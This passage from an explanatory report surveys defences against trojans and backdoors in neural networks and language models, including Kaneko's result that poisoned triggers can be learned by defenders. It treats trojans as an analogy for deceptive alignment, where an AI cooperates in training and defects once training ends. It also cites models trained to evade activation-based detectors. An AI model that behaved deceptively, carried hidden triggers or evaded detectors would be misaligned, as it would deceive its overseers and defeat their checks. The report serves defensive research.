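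Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its output. The defence takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no other inputs. It is a small, proved example of what interpretability researchers hope to do with neural networks, where a rarely used mechanism might reveal the trigger.

A neural network has no single path to measure, and looking for rare activity in each component may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample found by Thomas Read, a logical formula that differs from a simple, harmless one on exactly one input. On random inputs, every combination of values that a component can receive occurs at least one-eighth of the time, so the trigger produces nothing unusual in any component. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is active on only two possible inputs,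 one of which is the trigger. A detector for neural networks might similarly have to find the right way to describe the computation before anything looks suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in trojans mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates during training and stops when it detects that training is over. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because the trojan's trigger is chosen at random, and nothing would force a deceptive system to use a random trigger. They are therefore more hopeful about mechanistic defences than about those based on learning.

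### Whether poisoning makes a trojan recoverable

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who relies on poisoned data cannot hide the trigger's rule the way a cryptographer hides a key. Let V be the rule, with V(x) = 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set S of examples according to V and trains the model on them. If the trojan works on new inputs, the training must have learned V from those examples. A defender with a similar labelled set can run the same training and learn V too:

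$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

B checks whether the model produces the payload on x, and h_S is the resulting copy of the rule. If the trojan works on 95 per cent of triggered inputs and activates by mistake on 2 per cent of others, the copy will be wrong on at most 5 per cent of inputs. The defender needs no more examples than the attacker used. An attacker cannot install a rule by poisoning if no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples.

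Kaneko tested both possibilities on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used 10,000 triggered examples. The accuracies in the table weight triggered and other inputs equally, so 0.5 is chance.

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One number, in a secret position, is at least 512 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
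| A calculation with secret weights for all 16 numbers | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

With the harder rule, the models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender's accuracy was within 0.02 of the attacker's for all three.

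The argument is sound, but it assumes that the defender already has the labelled examples. Collecting them may take a lot of work. Gaperon, for instance, used 25,600 poisoned examples for each trigger. Kaneko tried to obtain labels with PICCOLO, a trigger-search method, for triggers that required several strings to appear together. This worked for up to eight strings, but with three or more, the defender needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed. The search was also given the exact payload as its target, which an auditor often doesn't have.

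The copy the defender recovers is also of limited use. It is another neural network that sorts inputs into triggered and ordinary ones, but it doesn't express the rule in words or identify the circuit. An auditor who knows the payload can already sort inputs this way by running the suspect model and looking at its output. The theorem is useful mainly because it rules out a secret that poisoning could install but no defender could learn from the same evidence.

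Kaneko's result therefore does not refute the impossibility theorems, which concern other attackers and a different task. The table compares what each attacker controls.

| How the attacker plants the trojan | What the auditor has | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a component to any classifier | Query access | No efficient auditor can detect it |
| Tampers with random numbers in training | All the weights | Detection is infeasible for certain networks with random features |
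| Edits a pretrained image classifier | All the weights | No efficient auditor can distinguish it from a harmless noisy copy |
| Replaces a function after a random trigger is chosen | The function and one input | Detection is efficient for learnable classes but infeasible for general circuits |
| Poisons the training data | The trained model and clean data | No detector works against every possible attack |
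| Poisons the labels of training data | The model and labelled triggered examples | The auditor can learn the trigger's rule |

Kaneko's theorem also does not cover attackers who use a secret key to optimise the poisoned inputs themselves. It concerns recovering the rule, so it does not prove that an auditor can tell whether a model is trojaned. Khilar's recovery of trigger words from fine-tuned weights is consistent with the theorem but does not show that recovery will always be practical.

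Kaneko's result is somewhat reassuring for a developer who controls training and worries only about poisoned web data, but not for a buyer who downloads finished weights, because the supplier may have edited them or tampered with the training.

### When the attacker knows the detector

Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the key. Research on trojan detection has often assumed that the attacker knows less, and many detectors have failed against trojans designed to evade them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites work in which researchers defeated activation-based detectors by training models to evade them, although this training can make a model lose some of its abilities.

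In Christiano and colleagues' game, the defender wins with high probability even though the attacker knows the detection method from the start, if the function class is learnable and the trojan is rare enough. Within their assumptions, the impossibility theorems cover even detectors not yet invented, so an auditor gains nothing by keeping a new method secret.

A defender can sometimes disable a trojan without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that averaging a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input can neutralise a trigger that changes the input only a little. The averaged answers stay reasonably accurate if the correct answers change smoothly as the input changes. But the defender has to know roughly how much the trigger can change the input, and an attacker who knows how much the defender alters the inputs can use a trigger that makes a larger change.

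Further training is less dependable. When Choudhary and colleagues trained their models for 20 more rounds on 1 per cent of the original data, the attack success rate for a traffic-sign model fell from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the rate stayed at or above 99 per cent for two of the three network designs.

A client could instead require the supplier to prove that it ran the agreed training correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and code, and producing it would take considerably more computation than the training itself. It would also help only a client who can specify the whole training procedure, which a bank that hires a company for its expertise usually cannot.
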